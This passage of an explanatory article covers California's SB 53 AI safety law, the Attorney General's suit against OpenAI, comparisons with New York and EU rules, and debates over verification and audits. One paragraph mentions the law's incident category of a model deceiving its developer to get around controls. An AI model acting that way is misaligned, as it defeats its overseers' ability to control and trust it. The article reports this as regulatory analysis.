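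The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It would take 400 violations at that rate to equal one maximum fine under SB 53. But SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, and a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more to the state than money.

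SB 53 also fits these facts poorly. Its transparency report covers models that a company gives to outsiders, and OpenAI was still experimenting with these models. The law does require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, might apply to the July attack if the deception also showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

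Bonta's claim that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" resembles the Midas Project's allegation. Under SB 53, such a failure is a violation when the policy is the company's published framework. The suit also shows how hard it is to check a company from outside, since the Attorney General has subpoena powers but says that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The *Los Angeles Times*' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his office's statement that the scope of the problem remains unclear because the company has not answered the office's detailed questions.

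OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News Bay Area that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, and that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major laboratory had found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, CBS News). No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

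Other governments have passed or drafted similar rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). New York amended its act in early 2026 to follow California's text closely. The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach, but *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, calls it the closest existing legislation to SB 53. Companies can show that they meet the act's duties for powerful general-purpose models by following a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025.

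| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| When the report is due | By deployment | By deployment | By the time the model goes on the EU market, with a short extension possible |
| Who reads it | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
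| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European regulator gets far more detail than Californians do, and the EU's fines are much larger. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million. The EU presumes that a model is risky enough for the strictest duties at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so a model like GPT-4.1 is more likely to be covered under EU law.

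Under the European code, a developer has to publish a summary of its model report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore meet all its European duties and still launch without a public card, and outsiders would have no way of knowing what the regulator had read. Someone choosing a model for a hospital would learn more from the short Californian report, although it covers only catastrophic risks.

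The state laws are similar for now but may diverge. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* points to a Michigan bill with no compute threshold, which would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. If five or ten more states write their own definitions, a developer could face a dozen sets of rules for one launch. The article recommends that states align their definitions with national and international standards.

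### Criticism and defence of SB 53

Critics complain most about verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

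The launches above support this criticism. An outsider can see that a card is six days late but can't establish that the law applied, because companies need not publish their compute figures. Legislators seem to have anticipated the problem. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A simple remedy would be to require each developer to state in its report whether the model passed 10^26 operations. If a model had no report, the regulator would have to ask the developer.

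The law bars developers from punishing staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These employees may be useful whistleblowers because they know when the tests ended and how much compute the company used. The law does not protect contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill.

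Earlier versions of the bill were stricter in other ways. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internal use confidential. A version described in a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. Two months later, another California Assembly analysis called the bill "very light-touch".

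SB 53 is narrow largely because Newsom vetoed a tougher bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, in 2024 after objections from the technology industry. Wiener has defended the narrower law as a good national standard. In February 2026 he said it was too early to judge its effect and predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Congress could still override SB 53, and President Trump signed an order in December 2025 discouraging state regulation of AI.

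The Carnegie report gives the fullest defence of SB 53. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence. Public bodies can then verify the companies' claims and write better rules later. The report says the law is not sufficient, and that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models, fuller reports to government on serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates its own development. Some of the contributors now work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, which gives them useful knowledge but also a stake in the approach.

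The argument is persuasive about why California started with disclosure, but weaker on the "verify" half, because the public report contains the company's summaries of tests it chose. The statute gives a state official who doubts a summary no power to rerun the test. The Reason Foundation, which favours the law's narrow scope, thinks the law's real test will be whether the reports contain useful information.

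California has begun to set up independent checks on AI companies. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, one of which requires auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, though an audit can reduce a company's legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. On 18 November he published recommendations from a group of experts. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order the emergency shutdown of a model. Until the legislature acts on these proposals, no one but the company that writes a report is required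 to check it.
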